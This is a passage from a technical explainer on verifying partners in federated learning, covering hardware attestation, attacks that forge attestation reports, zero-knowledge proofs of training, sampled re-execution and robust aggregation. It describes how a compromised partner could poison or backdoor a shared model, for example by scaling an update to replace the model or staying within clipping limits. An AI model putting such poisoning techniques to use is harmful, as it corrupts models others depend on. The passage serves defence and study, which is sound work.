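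Guo and colleagues describe a record as proof that at least one run of the code turned these inputs into these outputs. This leaves a small gap, because if training involves random choices, a hospital could run the approved program several times and submit the result it preferred.

#### Overhead

The researchers trained six models with four partners on Microsoft's cloud. They compared VerifiableFL with unprotected training and with a simpler arrangement that runs each partner's whole program in one confidential virtual machine. The table shows how much training slowed down.

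| Model | Type | Processor | Confidential virtual machine only | VerifiableFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | language | GPU | 1% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | language | GPU | 4% | under 10% |
| MobileBERT | text analysis | CPU | 4% | 5% |
| BERT | text analysis | CPU | 4% | 9% |
| VGG9 | images | CPU | 4% | 9% |
| LeNet | images | CPU | 7% | 11% |

VerifiableFL's overhead stayed below 12% in every case, and much of it came from moving the model between the separate machines used for each step. Signing a record took 4 milliseconds. Hashing took 0.7 seconds per gigabyte, so hashing the 130-gigabyte model from the US national laboratories would take about a minute and a half. Auditing ten partners over a hundred rounds took 0.2 seconds and required 2 megabytes of storage.

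Guo and colleagues report that the training exclave ran for 8,659 seconds over ten rounds, or about 866 seconds per round. Rizzini and colleagues list the same 866 seconds for evidence of correct training, so their figure appears to be the time for the training itself, most of which a hospital would spend anyway.

#### The tested version

The full design needs changes to AMD's firmware. On current AMD processors, a confidential virtual machine uses a secret key, kept in its memory, to communicate with the security processor. An exclave must not hold such a secret, so the researchers propose a page of memory that only the exclave and the security processor can use.

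Guo and colleagues couldn't make this change because the firmware is proprietary. For the tests, they replaced the security processor's signing function with a virtual one, which is software that runs inside the virtual machine at a higher privilege level than the training code. They acknowledge that this version is slightly less secure. Software holds the signing key, so an attacker who can read the virtual machine's protected memory might obtain it and sign false records. The overhead figures should still be close to those of the full design, since a request to AMD's real security processor took less than 7 milliseconds.

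VerifiableFL doesn't try to detect poisoning that happened before training began.

### Farms that check the coordinator

Lei and colleagues report on two deployments of attestation in federated learning. One ran for six months at three farm sites in New York and estimated soil nitrogen from photographs of plants. The other ran for ten months with data from ten weather stations in California and predicted how much water fields would lose the next day.

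In both, the partners use attestation to check the coordinator. Before a farm trains, its software requests an attestation report from the aggregation server in the cloud and compares the measured program with the open-source version. This assures the farm that the server will combine the updates as agreed without exposing them to the cloud company. The farms' own computers, which are Raspberry Pis, don't produce attestation reports.

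Lei and colleagues give a practical reason for this. NVIDIA FLARE's confidential mode needs a TEE at every participant, while their system needs one only in the cloud, so farms can use cheap computers. They also assume that participants aren't malicious, because a farm that poisoned the model would spoil its own predictions. This is sensible as an account of farmers' motives, but it doesn't cover a farm whose computer someone else controls.

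The reported overhead was under 2% of the time per round. This overhead comes from protecting a server that averages updates while small computers do the slow work of training, so it can't be used to estimate the overhead of attesting training at ten hospitals. Takagi and Hasegawa also have clients audit the server. Attestation of partners has so far been mostly limited to laboratory tests, such as those of Sentinel and VerifiableFL.

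### Forged reports

All of these systems assume that nobody outside a genuine TEE can sign a valid report. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) showed that this assumption can fail. The researchers attached a device to a server's memory and extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate". The device cost less than $1,000 to build, whereas earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000.

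With an extracted key, the researchers could sign a report for any program on any computer, without using a TEE. A hospital's server could therefore run a poisoned training program while the coordinator received a valid report with the approved measurement.

The attack also affects training on GPUs. Chuang and colleagues ran GPU workloads without any TEE protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation, partly by presenting a report from a different computer as their own. NVIDIA's GPU protection relies on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

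On AMD's latest server processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. They don't report extracting AMD's attestation key, which a separate security processor holds. The difference matters for VerifiableFL because its full design keeps its signing key in that processor, while the tested version keeps it in software.

But even an enclave depends on nobody being able to change its memory. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* describes another reported attack, in which someone with privileged software access and physical access to the motherboard could compromise the secrecy and integrity of protected virtual machines.

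TEE.fail built on WireTap, an attack on older Intel servers disclosed a month earlier. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, WireTap took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. The WireTap team used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on TEEs, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

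### Why it matters who owns the machine

Both attacks require physical access to a server, which is hard for outsiders to get in a large data centre with guards and access controls. Chuang and colleagues note that manufacturers designed server TEEs for such data centres and leave physical security to the operator.

In federated learning, attestation is often weakest against the partner it is supposed to verify, because that partner operates the hardware. A dishonest hospital could open its own server at any time and spend as long as it likes tampering with it.

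Physical attacks matter even at Hospital G, where the staff are honest and the intruder is probably working from far away. A key from one machine can sign reports that appear to describe another, so the intruder could buy a suitable server, extract its key and use it to forge reports for Hospital G. If the coordinator accepts any genuine Intel chip, it will accept these reports too.

The coordinator can prevent this by keeping a list of the ten chips it expects, as it does with the ten public keys. Chuang and colleagues mention a similar measure, in which users accept only particular processors they know are in secure locations. The intruder would then need the key from Hospital G's own server, which would require physical access to the server or an accomplice in the building.

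### The manufacturers' replies

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6. Intel maintains that its TEEs are not meant to protect against physical attacks of this kind. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix existing processors with an update, because the problem lies in how the hardware encrypts memory. They expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

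AMD took the same position, saying in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it has no plans to provide mitigations. The researchers recommend software countermeasures, but according to The Hacker News these are likely to be expensive.

Manufacturers sometimes fix problems that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns a different attack that also needs physical access. From December 2025, AMD released firmware updates for it and a status bit that shows whether a machine has the fix. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* explains that the attestation report can include this kind of information for an earlier attack. A coordinator should therefore check the firmware's status as well as the program's hash, and reject machines that lack the latest fixes.

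Anyone who relies on attestation also relies on the chip manufacturers to protect their keys. The Ritual engineer thinks that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys for the processors they ship, and that a government could compel them to hand over keys for particular machines, but calls this speculative. This is a remote concern for ten hospitals in one country, but it could matter more to governments that train a model together.

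### Attacks without physical access

In 2026, researchers published software-only attacks on AMD's TEE. Lei and colleagues list three of them, BreakFAST, Fabricked and Staleus, among the limitations of their farm system.

Tom's Hardware reports that the Fabricked attack gives a malicious host full read and write access to the memory of a confidential virtual machine. The host can also forge the attestation reports meant to reveal such tampering. The researchers say the attack works every time and requires neither physical access nor the ability to run code inside the virtual machine.

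For Hospital G, this is more worrying than TEE.fail. The "host" is whoever controls the computer running the virtual machine, and an intruder with administrator rights may already have that control. A list of approved chips doesn't help, because the attack takes place on the hospital's own, approved machine. The attack would also undermine VerifiableFL, because an exclave can withstand an attacker who reads its memory but not one who changes it.

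Unlike TEE.fail, some of these flaws may be fixable. Lei and colleagues leave it to the infrastructure provider to install the latest security updates. In a federated project, each partner has to install them, and the intruder at Hospital G may decide whether the hospital's server gets them.

### Restricting who may join

The WireTap researchers recommend that networks require further permission to join, instead of admitting anyone with a valid attestation report. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the two attacks either already had such restrictions or added them afterwards.

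The post describes two ways to establish who has custody of a machine. With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, a data centre operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. Intel has published the specification, but the tools weren't available when the engineer wrote the post, and AMD had announced no equivalent. Proof of Cloud, a joint project of several companies and networks, sends people to confirm that a machine is where its operator says it is. Each processor needs its own inspection, which would be manageable for ten servers but hard to scale to a large network.

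A reader of the post objected that such endorsements amount to trusting the big cloud companies instead of the hardware. The engineer agreed that users must also trust the operator, but argued that current TEEs can't be trusted when an attacker has physical possession of the machine, and that a well-guarded data centre addresses this weakness.

An endorsement from Hospital G that it controls its own server would help the coordinator reject reports from an intruder's machine elsewhere, but it wouldn't stop someone inside the hospital from tampering with the server. If the training ran in an independent data centre, neither the hospital's staff nor someone who had broken into its network would have physical access to the machine. But the hospital would then have to send its X-rays there, even if only in encrypted form, which federated learning was meant to avoid.

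## Can a partner prove that it trained as agreed?

Unlike attestation, a zero-knowledge proof of training would let Hospital C show that its update came from the agreed procedure without requiring the coordinator to trust a chip. Even an intruder with full control of Hospital G's servers, or physical access to their hardware, couldn't produce a valid proof for an update made any other way. The proof would also keep the X-rays hidden. However, it wouldn't show that the X-rays were labeled correctly, and producing it takes far more computation than the training itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two fields use each other's methods, explains that training is harder to prove than running a finished model because it takes a long time, each step depends on the one before, and it often involves random choices.

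### One training step as a set of equations

To prove a training step, the hospital writes every operation as an equation, which cryptographers call a constraint. These operations include calculating the gradient, which shows how much each parameter should change and in which direction.

The smallest possible model has one parameter, $w$, and predicts $y$ from $x$ as $wx$. If the error measure is $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx-y)^2$ and the step size is $\eta$, one training step consists of four equations:

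$$p = wx, \qquad e = p - y, \qquad g = e\,x, \qquad w' = w - \eta g.$$

Here $p$ is the prediction, $e$ the error, $g$ the gradient and $w'$ the new parameter. If all four equations hold, $w'$ is the correct result of the step. A real network has billions of such equations, plus some operations that aren't simple arithmetic.

The hospital keeps the example $(x, y)$ and the intermediate values $p$, $e$ and $g$ secret. The coordinator knows the starting model, the step size, the root of the hospital's registered dataset and the update. The hospital proves that it knows an example in the registered dataset for which all the equations hold.

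The coordinator can check this without repeating the arithmetic. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum, $C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik}B_{kj}$. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe how the *sumcheck* protocol checks a claimed sum of $2^n$ terms in $n$ short rounds, or about 20 rounds for a million terms. In each round, the hospital sends a short polynomial and the coordinator replies with a random number, which halves the number of terms still in question. At the end, the coordinator checks only a few values, which the hospital reveals from its commitments.

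This works because two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. A hospital that starts from a false sum has to send a false polynomial, and it can return to a true claim only if the coordinator's random number happens to be one of those points. Its chance of success over $n$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{n\,d}{|\mathbb{F}|},$$

where $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the number of values that the random number can take. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, use about $2^{254}$ values, so the chance is negligible. In practice the hospital derives the "random" numbers from a hash of its own earlier messages, which lets it send the whole proof at once.

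### Chaining the steps

A hospital may take a thousand training steps between receiving the shared model and sending its update. It commits to the model before the first step and after every step, producing commitments $C_0, C_1, \ldots, C_T$. The proof for step $i$ shows that the model inside $C_i$ follows from the model inside $C_{i-1}$. The coordinator checks that $C_0$ contains the shared model it sent out, that each step begins where the last one ended, and that the model inside $C_T$ matches the update.

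Checking a thousand separate proofs would be slow, so newer systems use *incrementally verifiable computation*. Each new proof also shows that the previous one was valid, so the coordinator needs to check only the last. Rizzini and colleagues expect such methods to keep the coordinator's work constant no matter how many training steps a partner runs. The partner's own work still grows with each step.

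The equations must also determine which examples go into each batch. Otherwise, a hospital could choose among several valid runs, as it can with VerifiableFL. The coordinator can prevent this by supplying a random seed that fixes the batches, but only after the hospital has registered its data.

### Why the proofs are expensive

Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, while neural networks work with fractions. The hospital therefore multiplies every value by a fixed scale and rounds it. With a scale of 100, $w = 0.53$ becomes 53 and $x = 1.27$ becomes 127. Their product, 6,731, has a scale of 10,000, so the hospital has to divide by 100 and drop the remainder before it can continue. The equation $p = wx$ turns into

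$$wx = 100\,p + r, \qquad 0 \le r < 100,$$

with $p = 67$ and $r = 31$. Without the limit on $r$, the hospital could claim that $p = 0$ and $r = 6{,}731$, which also satisfies the equation. Every rounded value therefore needs a proof that its remainder lies in the right range. The proof applies only to this whole-number version of the training, so the hospital must submit the update that this version produced.

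Non-linear functions cause a similar problem. A common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, but numbers modulo a prime have no natural sign. For such functions, provers show that every input-output pair they used is in a public table of all valid pairs. The tables can't be too large. Liao and colleagues limit theirs to 65,536 entries, far too few for the exponentials in softmax, the function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities. They therefore split each input into five parts, look up the exponential of each part and multiply the results, which works because $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$.

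Training adds a backward pass, which goes through the network from the last layer to the first and computes how much each parameter contributed to the error. It reuses the intermediate values from the forward pass, and in full training most layers need two matrix multiplications where the forward pass needed one. Rizzini and colleagues estimate that proving a training step takes about a hundred times as much work as proving inference (running the finished model). The extra multiplications can't account for all of that difference, part of which presumably arises because each training step covers a batch of many examples.

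AI chips are also poorly suited to producing these proofs. They are built to multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits, so each large multiplication has to be broken into several smaller ones. The prover also has to commit to all the intermediate values. Xia and colleagues cite a case in which committing to a single list of 268 million numbers and proving a statement about it took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor.

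### Reported costs

Only two of the thirteen federated systems in Rizzini and colleagues' survey use zero-knowledge proofs to cover all of a partner's training, and both work with very small models. One of them, Federify, trains a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model rather than a neural network. For the other, zkPPFL, the survey lists proving times of 50 seconds for a linear regression and 90 seconds for a neural network that identifies iris species. Its designers trained that network on 75 flowers and split the training into 90,000 pieces, each proved separately.

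Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) moved on to mid-sized image networks with a system called Kaizen, described in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. Rizzini and colleagues give its proving time as 6 to 22 minutes per step, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes for VGG-11, an image network. If Hospital C trained such a network on 40,000 X-rays in batches of 32, one pass through the data would take 1,250 steps. At 15 minutes per step, proving that pass would take about 13 days.

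Researchers have since extended these proofs to much larger models by proving less of the training. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on for selected layers. If a layer's parameters form a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, perhaps 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The proof still has to cover how the error is passed back through the frozen layers, but not any changes to their parameters, and a commitment to those parameters remains valid from one step to the next.

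Liao and colleagues proved complete LoRA steps, including the forward pass, backward pass and parameter update, for six language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving took 122 to 249 seconds per step on one data-centre GPU. Producing the commitments took a further 156 to 554 seconds. Each step covered a single example, whereas ordinary training uses batches. At those rates, one pass through 1,000 examples with the smallest model would take about 77 hours.

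*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs, at 16.8 seconds per step for a small adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice as large. Its method also combines proofs so that many steps can be checked together. A laptop took 7.6 milliseconds to check one step and 132 milliseconds to check 10,000, though producing those 10,000 proofs would have taken at least 47 hours. Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, so it is hard to tell how much of the speedup comes from a better method.

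| Source | Model | Proving time per step | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | mid-sized image networks | 6 to 22 minutes | under 1 second |
| Liao and colleagues | adapters for language models of 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 for commitments | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | adapters, model size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds | 0.008 seconds |

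These figures come from different machines, security levels and input lengths, and Xia and colleagues warn against comparing such results directly. They estimate that zkLoRA (which they call VeriLoRA) takes about a thousand times as much computation as the same training step without a proof.

Xia and colleagues also ran the zkLoRA code themselves, though their team shares a member with the zkLoRA team, so the test isn't fully independent. Checking a proof took 14% to 31% of the time needed to produce it, while the original figures imply about 1.5%. The coordinator would have to check proofs from ten hospitals, so it should plan for the higher figures.

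In the new measurements, revealing values from the commitment to the fixed parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 11.5 seconds whether the input was 64 or 2,048 tokens long. Revealing intermediate values took 6.2 seconds for the shorter input and 54.6 seconds for the longer one. With 13 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens, a step took 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte GPU and needed 45 gigabytes of memory, too much for a 40-gigabyte card. The fixed parameters therefore add a modest amount of time that a hospital can plan for, while longer inputs make every step slower and may require a different machine.

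### FlashProve and the lower cost of proving inference

Proofs of inference have advanced much further. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves that a particular language model produced a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. On one GPU, FlashProve handled about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was 18.78 megabytes, and checking it took 17 seconds on 24 processor threads.

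The overhead per GPU was about 72 times compared with running the model in ordinary software, and about 94 times under the heaviest load. This is still high, but much lower than the roughly thousandfold overhead of a LoRA step.

FlashProve benefits from a model that never changes. The prover takes about 39 minutes to commit to the parameters, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Full training changes every parameter at every step, so each step would need a new commitment. A hospital that trains only an adapter keeps part of this advantage, but it still has to prove the backward pass. FlashProve's speed therefore doesn't mean that proofs of training at the same scale will be practical soon.

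Its release also illustrates that, in any proof system, the running code may not match the design that was checked. The developers used Lean, software for checking mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol accepts only true statements. But according to Help Net Security, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. If a proof of training left out one equation by mistake, an intruder at Hospital G could exploit the omission, and the coordinator would still see a valid proof.

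### Proofs that a model is accurate

Some systems described as proofs of training prove only that the model performs well. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2025) call their method "Zero-Knowledge Proof of Training". Each partner trains a model, measures its accuracy on a test set supplied by the organiser, and proves that it calculated the accuracy correctly. The proof does not cover how the partner obtained the model. The partner also has the test set before it commits to a model, so it could train on the test images and get an excellent score.

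Liang and colleagues avoid this by changing the order of events:

1. The auditor chooses how to measure performance, such as the error on a set of texts, and what result is acceptable.
2. The trainer commits to the finished model.
3. The auditor reveals the test texts.
4. The trainer runs the committed model on them and proves the result.

The model is already fixed, so the trainer can't adapt it to the test. The amount of computation doesn't depend on how many training steps came before. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking took less than half a second. These times cover the model's main operations, measured separately, rather than a complete run of the protocol. The paper's title uses the term "proof of training", but the researchers state that they prove the outcome and not the steps that led to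 it.

In Taherpour and Wang (2026), *ZK-HybridFL*, each partner proves how large its model's error is on a private batch of its own data. The partners therefore don't have to share a test set, but a compromised partner can choose the data its model is tested on. An intruder at Hospital G who had relabelled pneumonia images as healthy could test the model on images with the same false labels, and the model would score well. Taherpour and Wang write that their system admits only "correctly trained updates", which is more than a proof about test results can guarantee. To reduce delays, their system lets a partner send its update at once and continue training while its computer produces the proof in the background.

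The prototype in *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025) proves even less. It is meant to let a partner show that the shared model's error on the partner's data is below a limit. The proofs took at most about half a second to produce, but Commey and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover only the comparison with the limit, not the calculation of the error. A partner could therefore enter any number below the limit and obtain a valid proof.

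In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) base the proof on how close the finished model is to the best possible one for its data, rather than verifying the whole training process. This suits simple models with a single, well-defined best solution, but a neural network for reading X-rays doesn't have one.

A coordinator that can see Hospital C's update has little use for a proof of accuracy on a shared test set, because it can run the test itself. Such proofs are useful when encryption hides the update or when the test data must stay at the hospital. Even then, a backdoored model can pass the test, because it is as accurate on ordinary X-rays as a model without a backdoor.

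### Repeating a sample of the steps

A coordinator could instead repeat part of a hospital's training and compare the results. The hospital first commits to the model after every step, along with the data and settings it used. The coordinator chooses which steps to repeat only after this, because a hospital that knew the selection in advance could do those steps honestly and falsify the rest.

Suppose a fraction $q$ of the steps is false and the coordinator picks $k$ steps independently at random. Each pick lands on an honest step with probability $1-q$. The coordinator misses the fraud only if all $k$ picks do, which has probability $(1-q)^k$. The chance of detection is therefore

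$$P = 1 - (1-q)^k.$$

If Hospital G takes 1,000 steps and the intruder falsifies 100 of them, $q$ is 0.1. Repeating 20 steps catches the fraud with a probability of 88%, and repeating 44 raises that to 99%. Either way, the coordinator would redo less than 5% of the hospital's work. Checking all ten hospitals would take less than half the computation that one hospital uses for training.

Detection is much less likely if the intruder falsifies only one step. The hospital's software could run 999 training steps as agreed, and the intruder could then replace the final model with a crafted one. With $q = 0.001$, repeating 44 steps detects this only about 4% of the time. Detection becomes more likely if the intruder has to keep renewing a backdoor. After 30 rounds with one false step in each, the coordinator would have had a 73% chance of catching at least one, though by then the shared model might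 have contained the backdoor for months.

The coordinator could do better by always repeating the last step and the steps that changed the model most, and choosing the other steps to check at random. The intruder would then have to spread the damage over many small steps, which raises $q$ and makes random checks effective again.

A system by Li and colleagues (2024), included in Rizzini and colleagues' survey, works this way. The server retrains the model for some of the partner's epochs (complete passes through the data), chosen at random, and compares the result with what the partner submitted. If they don't match, it rejects the update. The survey gives a checking time of 21.4 seconds for VGG-19, a larger relative of VGG-11, on a standard set of small photographs. The partner doesn't need special hardware or a proof, and does little more than its ordinary training.

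### When honest results don't match

Repeating a training step on a different computer rarely gives exactly the same numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, for example, $100 + 0.4$ rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and $100 + 0.8$ rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums among thousands of processing units, and different GPU models split them differently.

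These differences are tiny, but they change the hash of the result completely, so the coordinator can't compare hashes. It has to accept any result within a certain distance of its own. The differences also grow over successive steps, because each step starts from slightly different numbers. If the tolerance is too small, the coordinator rejects honest hospitals, and if it is too large, an attacker can hide changes within it.

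Proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, is meant to show that somebody really trained a model. The trainer keeps a log of intermediate models and the data used between them, and a verifier repeats selected parts of the training. Xia and colleagues write that the method takes little computation but gives only statistical guarantees. Published attacks have forged the log. An attacker who has a finished model can invent a series of intermediate models that leads to it, then alter training examples until each model appears to follow from the last, within the error the verifier tolerates. Registering the data beforehand should make this harder, because the attacker can no longer alter the examples to fit, but the verifier's tolerance for error remains.

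Partners can also make the calculations repeatable. If everyone's software performs the additions in the same fixed order, computers that run the training as agreed produce identical results, and the coordinator can compare hashes. This usually slows training, because the software can't use whichever order is fastest on a given chip.

Verde, a scheme for training on strangers' computers, combines repeatable calculations with a procedure for settling disputes. Several providers carry out the same training and publish hashes of their results. If the hashes differ, a referee finds the first point of disagreement by repeatedly halving the range of steps, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 steps. The referee then recomputes only the disputed operation to see who was wrong. Xia and colleagues note that this kind of scheme works as long as one of the providers is honest.

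TOPLOC, also from work on AI computation over the internet, checks inference instead of training. A provider sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values with each reply, and a verifier recomputes the values and compares them, allowing for small rounding differences. This can detect a provider secretly using a cheaper model, but it can't show whether a hospital followed the agreed training procedure.

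### Who may see the data?

All of these methods require the verifier to have the training data. Liang and colleagues raise this kind of objection to schemes that repeat training, because those schemes assume a third-party auditor can run it again. Verde needs several providers with the same data, which is no problem when a company rents computers to train on public text, but Hospital D can't repeat Hospital C's training without Hospital C's X-rays.

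Li and colleagues propose running the repeated training in a trusted execution environment on the server, which the partner reaches through an encrypted channel. The hardware then protects the hospital's data from the coordinator, which reverses the usual arrangement. Because the coordinator has physical access to that hardware, the hospital would have to trust the coordinator not to attempt an attack like TEE.fail. Some of the X-rays would also leave the hospital, though in encrypted form.

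An auditor could instead repeat the sampled steps inside the hospital, on a computer the auditor brings. The X-rays would then stay on the premises, and an intruder in the hospital's network would not control the auditor's machine. Such visits might be feasible once or twice a year, but not in every round.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover only a sample of the training steps. Liao and colleagues describe an earlier system, VeriML, in which a provider commits to its intermediate models and later proves randomly chosen steps. The verifier sees neither the data nor the models, and rounding differences don't arise because the proof fixes the arithmetic exactly. VeriML handled only linear models and shallow networks. If the same approach worked at Kaizen's 15 minutes per step, Hospital C could prove 44 of its 1,250 steps in 11 hours, instead of all of them in 13 days. That might be acceptable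 for a model that the hospitals update weekly, but the random sample would usually miss a single false step.

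## Can the coordinator spot a poisoned update by its numbers?

Proofs and attestation give the coordinator evidence of how a partner produced its update. If the updates arrive unencrypted, the coordinator can also examine their numbers. It can compare Hospital G's update with a fixed limit, with the other nine hospitals' updates, or with an update it computed itself from data it trusts. These comparisons take little computation and require nothing more from the partners, but each relies on an assumption about how hostile updates differ from honest ones.

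The coordinator can reject or down-weight updates whose numbers look suspicious, which is called anomaly screening. It can also keep all the updates and replace the average with a statistic that a few extreme values can't move far, which is called robust aggregation. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes seventeen defences of both kinds. All but one need a majority of the partners to be honest.

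### Medians and trimmed means

Suppose that for one parameter the nine honest hospitals send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2. Their average is 1.0. If Hospital G sends −10, the average of all ten falls to −0.1, and the parameter moves in the wrong direction.

The coordinator could take the median instead, separately for each parameter $j$:

$$\Delta[j] = \mathrm{median}\big(\Delta_1[j], \ldots, \Delta_n[j]\big).$$

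The median of ten values is halfway between the fifth and sixth in order of size. Both are 1.0 here, so the median stays at 1.0. Hospital G can't move it in this example because the three middle honest values are the same.

A trimmed mean drops the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. If $\Delta_{(1)}[j], \ldots, \Delta_{(n)}[j]$ are the values in order of size, it is

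$$\Delta[j] = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b}\Delta_{(i)}[j].$$

With $b=1$, the coordinator drops −10 and 1.2 and gets 0.975. Whatever Hospital G sends, the result stays between 0.975 and 1.025.

Both rules assume that honest values lie close together and that most partners are honest. They work well against a value of −10. But suppose Hospital G sends 0.8, which an honest hospital also sent. The average moves only to 0.98, and nobody could tell from the ten numbers which 0.8 is hostile. The trimmed mean is again 0.975, slightly further from 1.0 than the plain average.

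A 2% shift in one parameter does little harm, but an attacker can shift every parameter, choose the direction of each shift, and repeat this every round.

### Limiting the size of an update

Size is the easiest thing to check, and without a limit on it a single partner can take over the model. Suppose the shared model $w_t$ has almost finished training, so the honest updates are close to zero, and the attacker wants to replace it with a model $w^*$. If Hospital G sends the difference multiplied by ten, the average gives

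$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{10}\cdot 10\,(w^* - w_t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k \neq G}\Delta_k \approx w^*.$$

The factor of ten cancels Hospital G's weight of 1/10. Researchers call this model replacement.

Norm clipping prevents it. The coordinator chooses a limit $C$ and shrinks any longer update to that length:

$$\tilde\Delta_k = \frac{\Delta_k}{\max\big(1,\ \|\Delta_k\|/C\big)}.$$

Clipping shortens an oversized update without changing its direction. Hospital D's honest update has length 1.3, so with a limit of 1, clipping would shrink every entry to about 77% of its value. The hospital would lose some influence but still contribute, whereas a rule that rejected oversized updates would exclude its update.

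Clipping slows a persistent attacker but doesn't stop one. After clipping, Hospital G can directly move the model by at most $C/10$ in one round, but over 50 rounds the total could reach $5C$, five times the longest update that the coordinator accepts. The honest hospitals' updates will counteract the change if it makes the model worse on their own X-rays. A backdoor barely affects the model's performance on those X-rays, so their updates counteract it less.

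The choice of $C$ is a compromise, since a low limit slows honest training and a high one gives the attacker more room. Norm bounds rely on harmful updates being larger than honest ones. *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes them as only moderately effective because a more sophisticated attack can stay within them.

### Comparing directions

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two updates and ignores their lengths:

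$$\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_j) = \frac{\langle \Delta_i, \Delta_j\rangle}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_j\|},$$

where $\langle \Delta_i, \Delta_j\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A coordinator that screens by cosine assumes that honest updates point roughly the same way.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rule for small groups of organisations. The coordinator scales all updates to the same length, averages them, and drops every update whose cosine with the average is below a threshold. It can also weight the remaining updates by $1/(1-\cos)$, so that an update with a cosine of 0.9 counts four times as much as one with 0.6. Under several common poisoning attacks, the method lost less than 4% accuracy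 on average.

The threshold can be a fixed number or the average of all the cosines. An average adapts as training goes on, but some updates will almost always fall below it, even when nobody is attacking. Lesaignoux and colleagues warn that, without an attack, their procedure could exclude up to half of the honest partners, and they add a test for whether there is any reason to split the group. A threshold at the average could exclude more than half. If nine honest hospitals had a cosine of 0.80 and a tenth had 0.90, the average would be 0.81 and the coordinator would drop all nine.

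### Krum: choosing the update with the closest neighbours

Krum, a rule from 2017, selects the update that lies closest to its neighbours. If the coordinator expects at most $f$ hostile partners among $n$, it gives each update the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to update $i$. It applies the update with the lowest score and discards all the others. Multi-Krum, a less wasteful version, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Both assume that honest updates form a tight group, and they need $2f+2 < n$, so ten hospitals could allow for at most three hostile members.

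In the one-parameter example with $f=1$, each score is the sum of seven squared distances. An honest value of 1.0 scores 0.08. Hospital G scores about 840 if it sends −10, so Krum rules it out.

If Hospital G sends 0.8, its score is 0.23. The honest hospital that sent 1.2 scores 0.32, the highest of all ten. Multi-Krum with one exclusion would therefore drop that hospital and keep Hospital G. The average of the remaining nine is 0.956, which is further from 1.0 than the average of all ten.

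Even without an attacker, a coordinator that always excludes one of ten updates will exclude an honest hospital every round, and it will often be the same one.

### Comparing updates with a trusted reference

The coordinator doesn't have to judge the hospitals only by one another. In FLTrust, it holds a small, clean dataset and trains on it in each round to get its own update $\Delta_0$. Each partner receives a trust score,

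$$S_k = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0)\big),$$

and the coordinator combines the updates as

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j S_j}\sum_k S_k\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\,\Delta_k.$$

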